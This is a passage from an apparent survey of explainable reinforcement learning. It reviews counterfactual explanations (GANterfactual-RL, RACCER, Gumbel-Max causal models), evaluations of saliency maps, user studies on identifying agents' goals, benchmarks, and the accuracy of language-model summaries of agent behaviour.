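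The method suited this fault because the ship never moved in the images generated for the faulty agent, so participants only had to notice which object always stayed the same. Most questions about an agent also require the user to know how an object would have to change, and the images can show this only if they represent the agent accurately.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, checked this by feeding the images back to the agents. In Space Invaders and Pac-Man, the agent took the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases, partly because the training never tests whether the agent would take action a′ when shown the finished image. Their own method includes the action in the training. It groups recorded screens by the action the agent took and learns to translate a screen from one group into another, much as existing networks turn horses in photographs into zebras.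 The generator receives a screen and a target action. A discriminator classifies the result as real or generated and predicts which action the agent would take in it. The generator must also translate the result back into the original screen, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs only recorded screens and actions, so it works without access to the agent's network.

The agents took the intended action in 46% to 70% of these images. That is a large improvement, but in more than half of their images, two of the three Pac-Man agents still took a different action from the one in the caption. A program could run the agent on each image and discard the failures, but it would then have no answer for many situations.

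Huber and colleagues' user study used those three agents, one of which had learned to value eating blue ghosts, another eating power pills and the third staying alive. For each agent, participants saw five important moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and named the object that mattered most to the agent.

| Images shown with each moment | Participants | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
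| From the method of Olson and colleagues | 28 | 1.18 |
| From the method of Huber and colleagues | 23 | 1.65 |

The last group scored significantly higher than the first (p = 0.001) and the second (p = 0.038). Each group began with 30 people, but the researchers excluded anyone who had not looked at the counterfactual images. As in the study of goal conflicts by Eifler and colleagues, this one-sided rule may account for some of the advantage.

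Knowing what an agent valued did not help participants judge which agent would score more points or survive longer, since that also takes some skill at Pac-Man. Participants who saw no images were more satisfied than those who saw the older method's images (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5), and those who saw the newer images were no more satisfied than either group. Some participants complained of visual flaws.

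### States that the agent could actually reach

A small change to an image may correspond to a large change in the world. A robot on the wrong side of a canal could be ten metres from a spot where it would act differently, but have to drive a long way to the nearest bridge to get there. Conversely, an empty market looks very different from a crowded one, but the robot may only have to wait for the crowd to leave.

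Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore measure distance by what it takes to get from the current state to the new one. Their program searches for a sequence of actions with a low total penalty

L = αR + βF + γC,

where α, β and γ are weights.

- R is the number of actions in the sequence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose these actions itself. Gajcin and Dusparic call this criterion fidelity, but it does not involve a simplified model.
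- C is 1 minus the probability that the agent takes a′ once the sequence is over. It allows for events outside the agent's control, such as a new crowd arriving.

The second criterion prevents explanations that are true but give a false impression of how the agent behaves. In one example, an agent has to collect either a red or a blue key before it can open a door, and it always prefers the blue one. Saying "It would have gone to the door if it had the red key" is correct but misleading, given that preference.

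Suppose a user asks when the delivery robot would take the market, and the program compares two ways to reach such a state. The robot could wait at the depot for one step, which it chooses 20% of the time, and the crowd would then thin enough in half of cases. Or it could first make a three-step delivery next door. It chooses each of those steps 90% of the time, and the crowd is then thin enough in 80% of cases. With equal weights and a limit of 20 actions, the penalties are as follows.

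| | R | F | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the depot | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| Deliver next door first | 0.15 | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

The program would report that the robot takes the market after a delivery next door, even though waiting is shorter.

One weakness is that F depends on action probabilities, which an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value does not have. The program calculates them from the Q-values with the softmax function, so the result depends on the scale of the rewards, as it does with CAPS. At the depot, Q-values of 14 and 13 give the ring road a probability of 73%. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would raise this to almost 100%, and the program might then choose a different explanation.

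To find the best sequence, the program builds a tree of possible futures.

1. The current state is the root of the tree.
2. The program follows a path from the root to a state it has not yet explored, preferring branches with low penalties but also giving a chance to branches it has seldom tried.
3. From that state it tries every action, sampling the result when chance is involved.
4. It calculates the penalty of each new state. To estimate C, it simulates the sequence of actions ten times.
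5. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the agent would not take a′ and returns the remaining state with the lowest penalty.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on two small grid games. In one, an agent has to get a clear shot at a dragon while trees regrow in its path. The tree search found an answer for 75% of the questions, and in every answer the agent did take the requested action. Huber and colleagues' method always produced an answer, but only 58% of its answers were right, and a quarter of its states broke the rules of the game. That method was designed for images rather than grids, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. Most of the questions that the tree search could not answer were about actions that a well-trained agent would never take there. It could be useful to tell a user that the agent would never take an action, but finding no answer in 300 rounds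 of search does not prove this.

In a study of the dragon game, 121 people saw explanations from one of the two methods and then predicted the agent's actions in new situations. They were right 76% of the time with reachable states and 71% with generated ones (p = 0.0185). The advantage is small, and the study had no group without explanations. When participants picked the cheaper or the faster of two agents, both groups did little better than chance. Participants also did not rate the reachable states as significantly more actionable, although the method is mainly meant to show a practical route to another outcome.

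All of these explanations describe what the robot would do if certain things happened next. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a version called RACCER-Rewind that changes the agent's past instead, which would allow an answer such as "The robot would have taken the market if it had set out an hour earlier." Another version, RACCER-Advance, still uses future events but replaces the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which reduces the computation needed.

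### What would have happened in this episode

People also ask whether a different action would have changed the result. Suppose the robot takes the ring road, gets a flat tyre from a nail at the depot gate, and delivers the parcel late. Someone asks whether the parcel would have arrived on time if the robot had gone through the market. Both routes go through the gate, so the tyre would have gone flat either way. But a simulator that draws new random events will nearly always show the parcel arriving on time, because nails are rare. Simulating a rejected action this way, as some contrastive methods do, shows what usually follows from it. To find out what would have happened in a particular episode, the program has to change the action but keep that episode's random events, such as the nail.

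A structural causal model makes this possible by separating chance from everything else. It calculates the next state as

s′ = g(s, a, U),

where U stands for all the chance events in that step. The program works out which values of U are consistent with what happened, replaces the action, and calculates the result with the same U.

U is usually unknown, and the probabilities of each outcome do not determine it. Suppose the robot collides in 10% of drives through the market at normal speed and in 5% at half speed. It has just collided at normal speed, and the user asks whether driving at half speed would have prevented the collision. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1.

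| | Collision at normal speed | Collision at half speed | Chance that half speed would have prevented this collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | U below 0.1 | U below 0.05 | 50% |
| Model 2 | U below 0.1 | U above 0.95 | 100% |

Both models predict the same collision rates, so no amount of data can show which is right. Each drive happens at only one speed.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, deal with this by adding an assumption that they call counterfactual stability. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i under the action taken and p′_i its probability under the alternative. If outcome i occurred, the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if

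p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i.

In other words, the ratio of new to original probability must be higher for j than for the outcome that occurred. Suppose slowing to half speed changes the probability of arriving on time from 60% to 35%, of arriving late from 30% to 60%, and of a collision from 10% to 5%. The ratios are 0.58, 2 and 0.5. If the robot arrived on time at normal speed, then at half speed it might have been late, since 2 is higher than 0.58, but it could not have had a collision, since 0.5 is lower.

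Their Gumbel-Max model satisfies this condition. It gives every possible outcome j a random number g_j, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome that occurs is the one with the largest value of

log P(j | s, a) + g_j.

To answer a question about an episode, the program draws random numbers that would have produced the recorded outcome, then reuses them with the probabilities for the other action. It repeats this many times because many sets of numbers fit the recorded outcome.

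The assumption can be false, even though it sounds reasonable. A slower robot might have met a cart that actually crossed the market before the robot got there, and the data would not show this. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge this problem and propose a use that does not require every answer to be right. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a treatment policy on records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the one that had treated the patients, although the new policy was much worse. The counterfactual estimate of its average result was just as wrong. But the program could also list individual patients, including the 10% who had died and whom the new policy would supposedly have saved. In one such case, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor who checked the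 patient's chart would have seen this mistake, which did not show in the averages.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the same causal model to find the best alternative that changes at most k of the recorded actions. The limit keeps the answer close to what happened, so that a person can learn from it. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still available. The program calculates

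h(s, r, c) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c′)],

where P is the probability of reaching s′ given the recorded episode, and the sum runs over all s′. If a is the recorded action, c′ = c. Otherwise c′ = c − 1, and when c is 0 only the recorded action is allowed. Starting from the last step and working backwards, the program fills in a table of these values instead of trying every combination of changes, and the result is provably the best on average under the model.

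They applied it to records of 73 people who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each had 10 to 20 weekly sessions, and the therapist chose one of 11 themes for each session. With three changes allowed, the expected result improved by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient it improved by 9.5%, mainly by replacing sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active from about the time the depression worsened. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found these replacements sensible.

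Tsirtsis and colleagues take the small gains as a sign that most therapists had chosen almost as well as possible. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the program could recommend a theme only if the records contained it at the same level of severity, so it could not find a better choice that no therapist had tried. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on the Gumbel-Max assumption. They did not test whether therapists would learn anything from the explanations.

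These explanations account for the result of an episode, whether a person or an agent chose the actions. To learn about the agent itself, a user can ask for the smallest change to its policy that would make it behave differently overall. *BXRL* (2026) describes COUNTERPOL, a method that adjusts a policy to reach a target reward while keeping its action probabilities as close as possible to the original ones. The paper also adapts the method to targets for a particular behaviour. For example, a car might have far fewer collisions if it slowed down rather than sped up when another vehicle was close ahead, and otherwise drove as before. Several changes may be equally small, and the one the method returns can depend on its starting point. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to set up such comparisons from a user's question.

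### Testing what a saliency map seems to show

Researchers can also change the situation to test whether an explanation obtained another way is true. Saliency maps are good candidates for such tests because people readily read intentions into them. In the game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, trained agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, letting the ball bounce around behind the wall. A saliency map may highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it.

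Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of trained agents. Forty of the claims were about why the agent behaved as it did, not just where it was "looking", but only three came with any further experiment. Some were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Many saliency maps rely on a kind of counterfactual, since they blur or cover part of the screen and measure how the agent's output changes. But the game could never produce a blurred screen, and the agent's response to one may be weak evidence of how it plays. Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself, using a version of Breakout that let them move each object. They tested the claim that the map highlights the bricks because the agent has learned to recognise a tunnel and aim at it. If that were true,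 the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. They shifted the wall sideways, and in other tests reflected it from left to right, with and without the ball and paddle. The highlighting did not follow the tunnel. Even when the ball, paddle and bricks kept the same positions relative to one another, a tunnel on the other side produced a different pattern of highlighting.

The experiment rules out the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels and aims at them wherever they are, but the agent may still have learned to use tunnels in the places where it usually makes them. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a map that highlights the crowd whenever the robot avoids the market. An engineer could test whether the crowd is the reason by moving it to the ring road and seeing which way the robot goes.

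## Whether explanations help people judge trained agents

Most experiments so far have tested one or two methods, and each experiment used its own agents and questions. Reward bars helped people work out what a driving agent valued, and HIGHLIGHTS clips helped them pick the better Pac-Man player, but we can't tell from these results which method works better in general. Only 55 of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières surveyed tested their method on users, so many methods have no results to compare.

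### Tasks with right and wrong answers

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it changes what people do, which they call actionability. The right test depends on who needs the explanation. Developers need explanations for debugging, when they look for faults before an agent goes into use or after it has made a mistake. People who work alongside the agent need them for teaming. The table applies the proposed tasks to the delivery robot.

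| Purpose | Task | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predict the next action | Which road will it take? | Easy to guess, and reveals little about a long task |
| Debugging | Identify the goal | Did it learn to be fast or to avoid collisions? | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Debugging | Identify the sub-goal | Is it heading for a charger or a customer? | No objective way to establish the true sub-goal |
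| Debugging | Find a change that alters the action | What would make it take the market? | A counterfactual explanation often contains the answer |
| Teaming | Complete a task together | How many parcels do a courier and the robot deliver in an hour? | A team may do well without explanations |
| Teaming | Avoid conflicts | How often do they block each other? | Hard to measure |

Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take, although these times are noisy. They recommend including a group that gets no explanations, to check how well people do by guessing.

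### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four methods on the same task. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal:

- eating dots;
- eating energy pills, and the ghosts that turn blue and edible afterwards;
- staying alive;
- losing a life as quickly as possible.

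Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and picked that agent's goal from the list. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each of 100 people recruited online answered four questions per method, which gave 400 answers for each of these explanations:

- a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training;
- a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, based on splitting the Q-value by time;
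- a sentence naming the agent's next action;
- a saliency map for the next action, made by a method called SARFA.

Participants also gave their confidence in each answer, and rated each method from 1 to 5 for how easy it made the task and how well they understood the explanation. "Confident" in the table includes "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Ease | Understanding |
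|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for all four goals, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The paper reports no test of the overall figures against chance, but an accuracy of 34.9% over 400 answers is unlikely to be luck. Most of this advantage over guessing came from the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs. They identified it correctly 50.5% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other three.

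Learning the agent's next action seemed to help participants identify the agent that tried to stay alive, which they did 46.5% of the time. However, they chose this goal for 144 of the 400 questions, and random guesses made at that rate would have identified this agent 36% of the time. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people thought mattered for a given goal differed from those the network used.

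The results for individual participants show the same pattern. About 5 people in 100 would get at least three of the four questions right by guessing. Forty-four people reached that score with the video, compared with 9 with expected rewards, 8 with the next action and 5 with saliency maps.

The video showed the agent playing, so participants may have recognised the goal just by watching. The study had no comparison group that saw ordinary clips and none that saw no explanation, so it cannot show that choosing a similar moment from training adds anything. Towers and colleagues also report that several participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that the agents sometimes did poorly at their goals. They trained only one agent per goal, so some of the results may be due to how those four agents happened to play.

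### Whether people know when they have understood

With the video, confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy. Participants were right 31% of the time when they felt unconfident and 60% when they felt very confident. With the next action, they were right only 21% of the time when very confident.

Ratings were also a poor guide to which method worked. Participants reported understanding the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, although their accuracy with the sentence was close to chance. They were second most accurate with expected rewards but rated them lowest for ease and understanding.

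Towers and colleagues also found little or no correlation between participants' ratings of a method and their accuracy with it. This is weaker evidence than the differences between methods. When people are close to guessing and answer only four questions, their scores depend mostly on luck, so ratings can't be expected to predict them.

Even an explanation with no content can get good ratings. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people chess tactics using explanations that the researchers had written. One group read useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Another read empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third received none. Participants given useful explanations scored significantly higher on later puzzles than those given empty ones, but not significantly higher than those given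 none. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), by the same researchers, repeated the comparison with 189 people, who had to choose the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. Average errors were 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. People were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. But those who made smaller errors tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32), so some ratings are related to performance. Neither study asked people to judge a trained agent, but both suggest that studies that do could use explanations that sound relevant but add nothing as a stricter baseline.

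### What ratings can add

Gyevnar and Towers recommend using ratings alongside objective tasks, partly because an explanation can't help people who dislike it too much to use it. This is plausible, but they mention it only briefly and offer no evidence. In the study of goal conflicts by Eifler and colleagues, a quarter of first-time users who could ask for explanations never did. Dislike may not have been the reason, but tests that make everyone read an explanation can't show how many people would choose not to.

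Ratings can also reveal people who are confident but wrong. Gyevnar and Towers warn that such people may be worse off than with no explanation. A test that measured only accuracy would not distinguish them from people who knew they were guessing.

Working with an agent can have drawbacks that the score does not measure. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people each played four rounds of a cooking game with a trained agent. The agent either stayed silent or announced in text or speech what it was about to do, such as fetching an onion. The average score was 114 with announcements and 125 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

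Participants who received announcements improved by 9.3 points per round, compared with 4.6 for the others (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But if the scores are averages over the four rounds, these rates imply that the groups with announcements began about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind, so they may have improved faster because they started lower.

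The clearest result came from a questionnaire in which participants rated their bond with the agent on a scale from 1 to 7. The speaking agent scored 3.23, compared with 4.26 for the agent that used text and 4.65 for the silent one. The agent chose its next subtask again at every time step, so it could announce one thing and then do another. The announcements matched its choice at that moment, but participants took them as commitments. One participant in the text group noticed the mismatches and began to watch what the agent did rather than rely on its announcements.

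### Scoring explanations without people

Automatic benchmarks avoid the cost of recruiting participants. *XRL-Bench* uses three kinds of test to score methods that rank the features of a state by how much they influenced the agent's action.

- **Masking.** The program replaces the top-ranked features with a fixed value, such as zero, and counts how often the agent still takes the same action. It then repeats this with the bottom-ranked features. A good ranking gives a low count for the top features and a high count for the bottom ones.
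- **Noise.** The program changes some features slightly at random. The agent's output should change more when these are top-ranked features.
- **Stability.** The program changes the state slightly, produces a new explanation and measures how much the explanation changed in relation to the state.

*XRL-Bench* describes its masking and noise tests as tests of fidelity, although neither compares the agent with a simplified model. The two kinds of test can also contradict each other. In Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, the benchmark team's own method, TabularSHAP, came first of seven in the masking tests. But adding noise to the features it ranked highest changed the agent's output less than adding noise to those it ranked lowest (0.452 compared with 0.522). The team attributes such results to the imprecision of noise tests.

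Masking has weaknesses too. Suppose the delivery robot takes the ring road when the market is crowded, or when it is both raining and dark. When all three conditions hold, masking the crowd would not change the robot's choice, because rain and darkness together are enough. The test would count against an explanation that ranked the crowd first, though the crowd alone would also have been enough. A stability test can also mislead, because an explanation that always named the battery would get a perfect score.

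A ranking can pass all of these tests and still leave people unable to judge the agent. People told only that crowding mattered most cannot tell whether the robot seeks or avoids crowds. SARFA is the only method that appears in both *XRL-Bench* and the goal-identification study. It came last of five methods on five of the eight fidelity scores in the benchmark's image games, and people in the goal-identification study did no better than chance with it. One method that did badly in both is not enough to show whether a higher score would mean better human judgement.

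### Small games, lay participants and missing comparisons

Nearly all of these studies use simple games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of trained agents only in settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Viewers can take in a Pac-Man screen at a glance and already know what the game is about, but they have neither advantage with an agent that controls a power network.

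Most participants are also lay people recruited online, whereas debugging is usually done by engineers. *XRL-Bench* describes how engineers at the games company NetEase used TabularSHAP to debug a game-playing bot. The bot kept attacking twice before using a special skill, when it should have used the skill after one attack. The explanation showed that the bot's input listed the skill as unavailable, and the engineers traced this to a programming error. After they fixed it, the bot learned the right sequence. The explanation helped them find the error, but nobody measured how long they would have taken without it.

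New studies still use different tests. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) asked 12 people about two explanations, and 75% said of each that it made sense without rereading. *ReShap* (2026) combines trust ratings with a prediction task, in which participants read a simplified policy and work out the agent's action. That task tests whether people can follow the simplified policy, but their answers will be right about the agent only where the simplified policy matches the agent's own.

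Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a common test based on repair. They would give a language model that writes and runs code a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, and ask it to fix the agent. The score is

(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken),

where each P is the agent's average performance, and the program limits the result to between 0 and 1. If a healthy delivery agent averages 14 points, a broken one 6 and the repaired one 12, the score is 0.75. If the language model could reach only 10 points without an explanation, for a score of 0.5, the method gets credit for the remaining 0.25.

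The proposal has no results yet. It would compare methods such as reward decomposition, decision trees and HIGHLIGHTS on the same faults. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom rather than the cause. Since language models read explanations differently from people, they also plan to check the results against the judgements of about 12 experienced programmers.

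## Language models that describe an agent from records of its behaviour

Hayes and Shah's templates can describe an agent only with conditions that someone has listed in advance. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, doesn't need such a list. Given a record of the delivery robot's trips, it might write, "The robot avoids the market when it is crowded, to keep the parcel safe." A user could check against the record whether the robot avoids the market when it is crowded, but the reason given is a guess.

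### From recorded episodes to a summary

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarise a whole policy. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to longer tasks. The method has six steps.

1. The program runs the trained agent for a number of episodes, 50 in the simpler tasks.
2. A captioner turns each observation and action into words. In these experiments it was a set of hand-written rules. For the delivery robot, a caption might read, "At the depot. The market is crowded. Next action: take the ring road."
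3. The program stores the captions with the episode number and the reward so far.
4. It puts this record into a prompt that also describes the task and asks for recurring patterns, statistics and inconsistencies. If the record is too long, the language model summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries.
5. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes several candidate summaries. There were ten in the first version.
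6. The program selects one of them.

For the last step, a second model turns each summary Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program averages the lists to get a centre c, and ranks the K summaries by their distance from it:

dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖, where c = (1/K) Σ φ(Tᵢ).

It picks the summary in the middle of the ranking, the fifth closest of ten. Admoni and colleagues found that summaries near the centre tend to be general, while those further away include more specific details. This step compares the summaries only with one another, so if all ten contain the same mistake, the selected one will too.

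### Comparison with experts' summaries

The first version covered seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key and open a door. The final paper added two agents in Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. To test the language model's summaries, the researchers asked graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own summaries, following nearly the same instructions as the model.

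The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims. Recall is the share of an expert's claims that also appeared in the generated text. Precision is the share of the generated claims that the experts accepted, including claims they had not thought of. A partial match counted as half.

| | First version (2025) | Final version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents scored | 6 | 8 |
| Average recall | 0.814 | 0.840 |
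| Average precision | 0.819 | 0.839 |

The improvement comes entirely from the two Crafter agents, since the six MiniGrid agents have the same scores in both papers. Admoni and colleagues describe invented claims as rare, but at a precision of 0.84, a summary with ten claims loses 1.6 points, equivalent to about three half-right claims.

The experts also differed in what they noticed. For one agent, recall was 0.50 against one expert's summary and 0.92 against another's. Precision may be somewhat overstated, because it is easier to agree with a written claim than to come up with it. The experts had only watched the agents and could be wrong about the agents' reasons, so their agreement shows only that the text matched what a knowledgeable viewer would infer.

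### Comparison with HIGHLIGHTS videos

Both papers report the same user study, in which 192 people compared written summaries with videos made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This method selects varied moments where the choice of action matters most. Participants first watched a MiniGrid agent for two minutes, then rated both kinds of summary on eight statements. The written summaries scored higher on all eight, and 75.5% of participants thought they were better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

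The procedure favoured the text somewhat, because participants had just seen a long video of the agent and a second video had less to add. One of the eight statements was also about whether the summary offered insights not apparent from the first video.

In the second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary. For each of three agents, they chose which of three short clips showed the agent in the summary. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). But for the agent that could see only nearby squares, people who had read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008).

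### Why a stated motive is an inference

The language model receives captions of what the agent observed and did, but no information about how the policy calculated its actions. The delivery robot's record would look the same whether the robot had learned to avoid collisions or to avoid noise. Any motive in the summary is therefore an inference, based partly on what the language model has learned from other text about how people and robots behave.

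One summary of an agent that had to get past walls to reach a goal included the claim, "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." All the experts who judged this agent rejected the claim. MiniGrid agents can move, turn and handle objects, but they have no action for checking. They receive their whole field of view at every step. The language model probably generated the claim from captions that mentioned walls and from the agent's success in avoiding them.

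A sample summary in the first paper, about an agent trained to reach a door quickly, contains other errors. It refers to 70 episodes, but the program had recorded 50, and 70 was the maximum length of an episode. It also suggests that the agent has a limited range of vision and must move closer to detect distant objects, but the agent could see every square within a 180-degree field in front of it. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because it included an instruction to work out the field of vision and a note that the agent might see only part of the grid. Finally, the summary suggests that variation in the agent's actions might help it discover better routes, although its training was over.

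The summary for this agent had a precision of 0.864, the highest of the six MiniGrid agents. The papers do not list which claims the experts accepted, but the score suggests that agreement with people who have watched a video does little to rule out such errors.

Readers can also mistake an inference for a fact about the agent's design. One participant wrote that the text had revealed "many strategies and code that the agent is using", including a rule to turn right at walls. Nobody had written such a rule, since the agent was a neural network trained by trial and error. Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, an outline of her doctoral research, that summaries become harder to check against an agent's behaviour as they become more abstract and fluent.

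### Prompting from a decision tree

One remedy is to give the language model a simplified version of the policy as well as a description of the situation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate the agent. To explain an action, their program follows the tree's tests from the root to the action and puts this path into words with a template. The language model's prompt contains the worded path, the action, a description of the task and some example explanations.

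The researchers tested the method on a simulated rescue team. An engineer who heads east might be going to explore a room or to clear rubble, and the decision path can help to show which. If the path tests only whether rooms are unexplored, the engineer is probably exploring. The agents followed hand-written policies, so the researchers knew each agent's real strategy, and a human expert checked how often GPT-4's explanations identified it. The table shows the results for agents that explored everything before clearing rubble or rescuing victims. Each column covers 20 situations.

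| Information in the prompt | Long-term goal | Short-term goal | Action fits either strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Recorded states and actions | 40% | 70% | 0% |
| Neither | 20% | 40% | 0% |

The zeros show that a language model can get an agent's motive badly wrong. Its explanations may have reflected the common expectation that a rescue team would go straight to the rubble. The tree corrected this, but even with the path, the explanations named the agent's specific goal in only 35% of the situations in the last column.

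The advantage was smaller for agents that cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they could. For these agents' short-term goals, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 40% of the time with the path and 75% with recorded states and actions. In another test, a language model ranked GPT-4's explanations of a Pac-Man agent as the most correct of the three in 32% of cases when the prompt included the path, and in 40% when the prompt included no information about the agent's behaviour. A language model can write correct statements about Pac-Man without any information about a particular player.

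Zhang and colleagues also report that people predicted the agent's actions more accurately with the method's explanations, and that lay participants found it hard to recognise invented facts. The explanations are based on the tree, so they can be wrong where the tree behaves differently from the agent. The tree also needs inputs that a person can name. An earlier paper on the method, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), notes that this kind of tree does not work with dense inputs, such as image pixels.

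### Adding scores for the agent's inputs

Another remedy is to give the language model information from inside the agent's network. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each input contributed to an action. Their prompts included these estimates, the state, the action, the physics of the task and a list of common mistakes.

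They tested seven language models on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole and on Lunar Lander, in which an agent lands a spacecraft with three engines. They compared three ways of producing an explanation:

- a single prompt that guides the model through the reasoning step by step;
- a search in which the model criticises, rewrites and scores its explanation over four rounds;
- fine-tuning, which means further training, on 500 explanations per task that the model o1-preview had written and the researchers had checked.

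The researchers scored explanations of 15 situations per task for soundness, on a scale from 0 to 2. A sound explanation describes the action's effects correctly and connects them to the agent's goal. For example, an explanation scores 0 if it says an engine corrects a tilt that the engine would make worse. The table shows average soundness over three runs.

| Language model | Cart Pole, single prompt | Lunar Lander, single prompt | Lunar Lander, search | Lunar Lander, fine-tuned |
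|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.75 | 1.39 | 1.57 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.78 | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.42 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Search helped GPT-4o most, while the two smallest models gained more from fine-tuning. The smallest model also scored 2.00 in Lunar Lander when DeepSeek R1 criticised and scored explanations during the search, so its main difficulty seems to have been recognising a good explanation. Stronger models have since appeared, but their scores on these tasks would barely differ, because o1-preview already had full marks.

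Soundness mostly tests whether a text gets the physics right. A text can correctly explain how an engine reduces a tilt even if the agent fired that engine for another reason. A second score, which Belouadah and colleagues call fidelity, measures whether the text mentions the inputs with the highest estimated contributions. This connects the explanation to the agent only as far as the estimates are accurate. Fidelity is also 0 whenever soundness is 0, which helps explain why the two averages were nearly always similar.

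The researchers also asked three language models to score 198 of the Lunar Lander explanations. The models' majority score for soundness matched the human score 76% of the time, but three-quarters of the explanations were fully sound, so giving every explanation full marks would have matched almost as often. The models identified only 25 of the 38 unsound explanations and 1 of the 12 borderline ones. They tended to give full marks to fluent texts that mixed a few correct statements with vague ones. The abstract reports a weighted kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, of 0.77, but for these 198 explanations it was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity.

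### Turning the text into rules

A more direct check is to follow an explanation and see whether it leads to the agent's actions. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) do this in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* by converting text into rules.

1. A user asks when the agent takes an action, and a language model turns the question into a database query.
2. The program retrieves the matching records and sorts each measurement into levels, such as "low" and "high".
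3. It groups similar situations, keeps the common ones and looks for conditions that they share.
4. A template puts these conditions into a sentence.
5. The program turns the explanations for all the actions into rules. If a situation fits rules for several actions, it favours the action that the agent took most often under those conditions.
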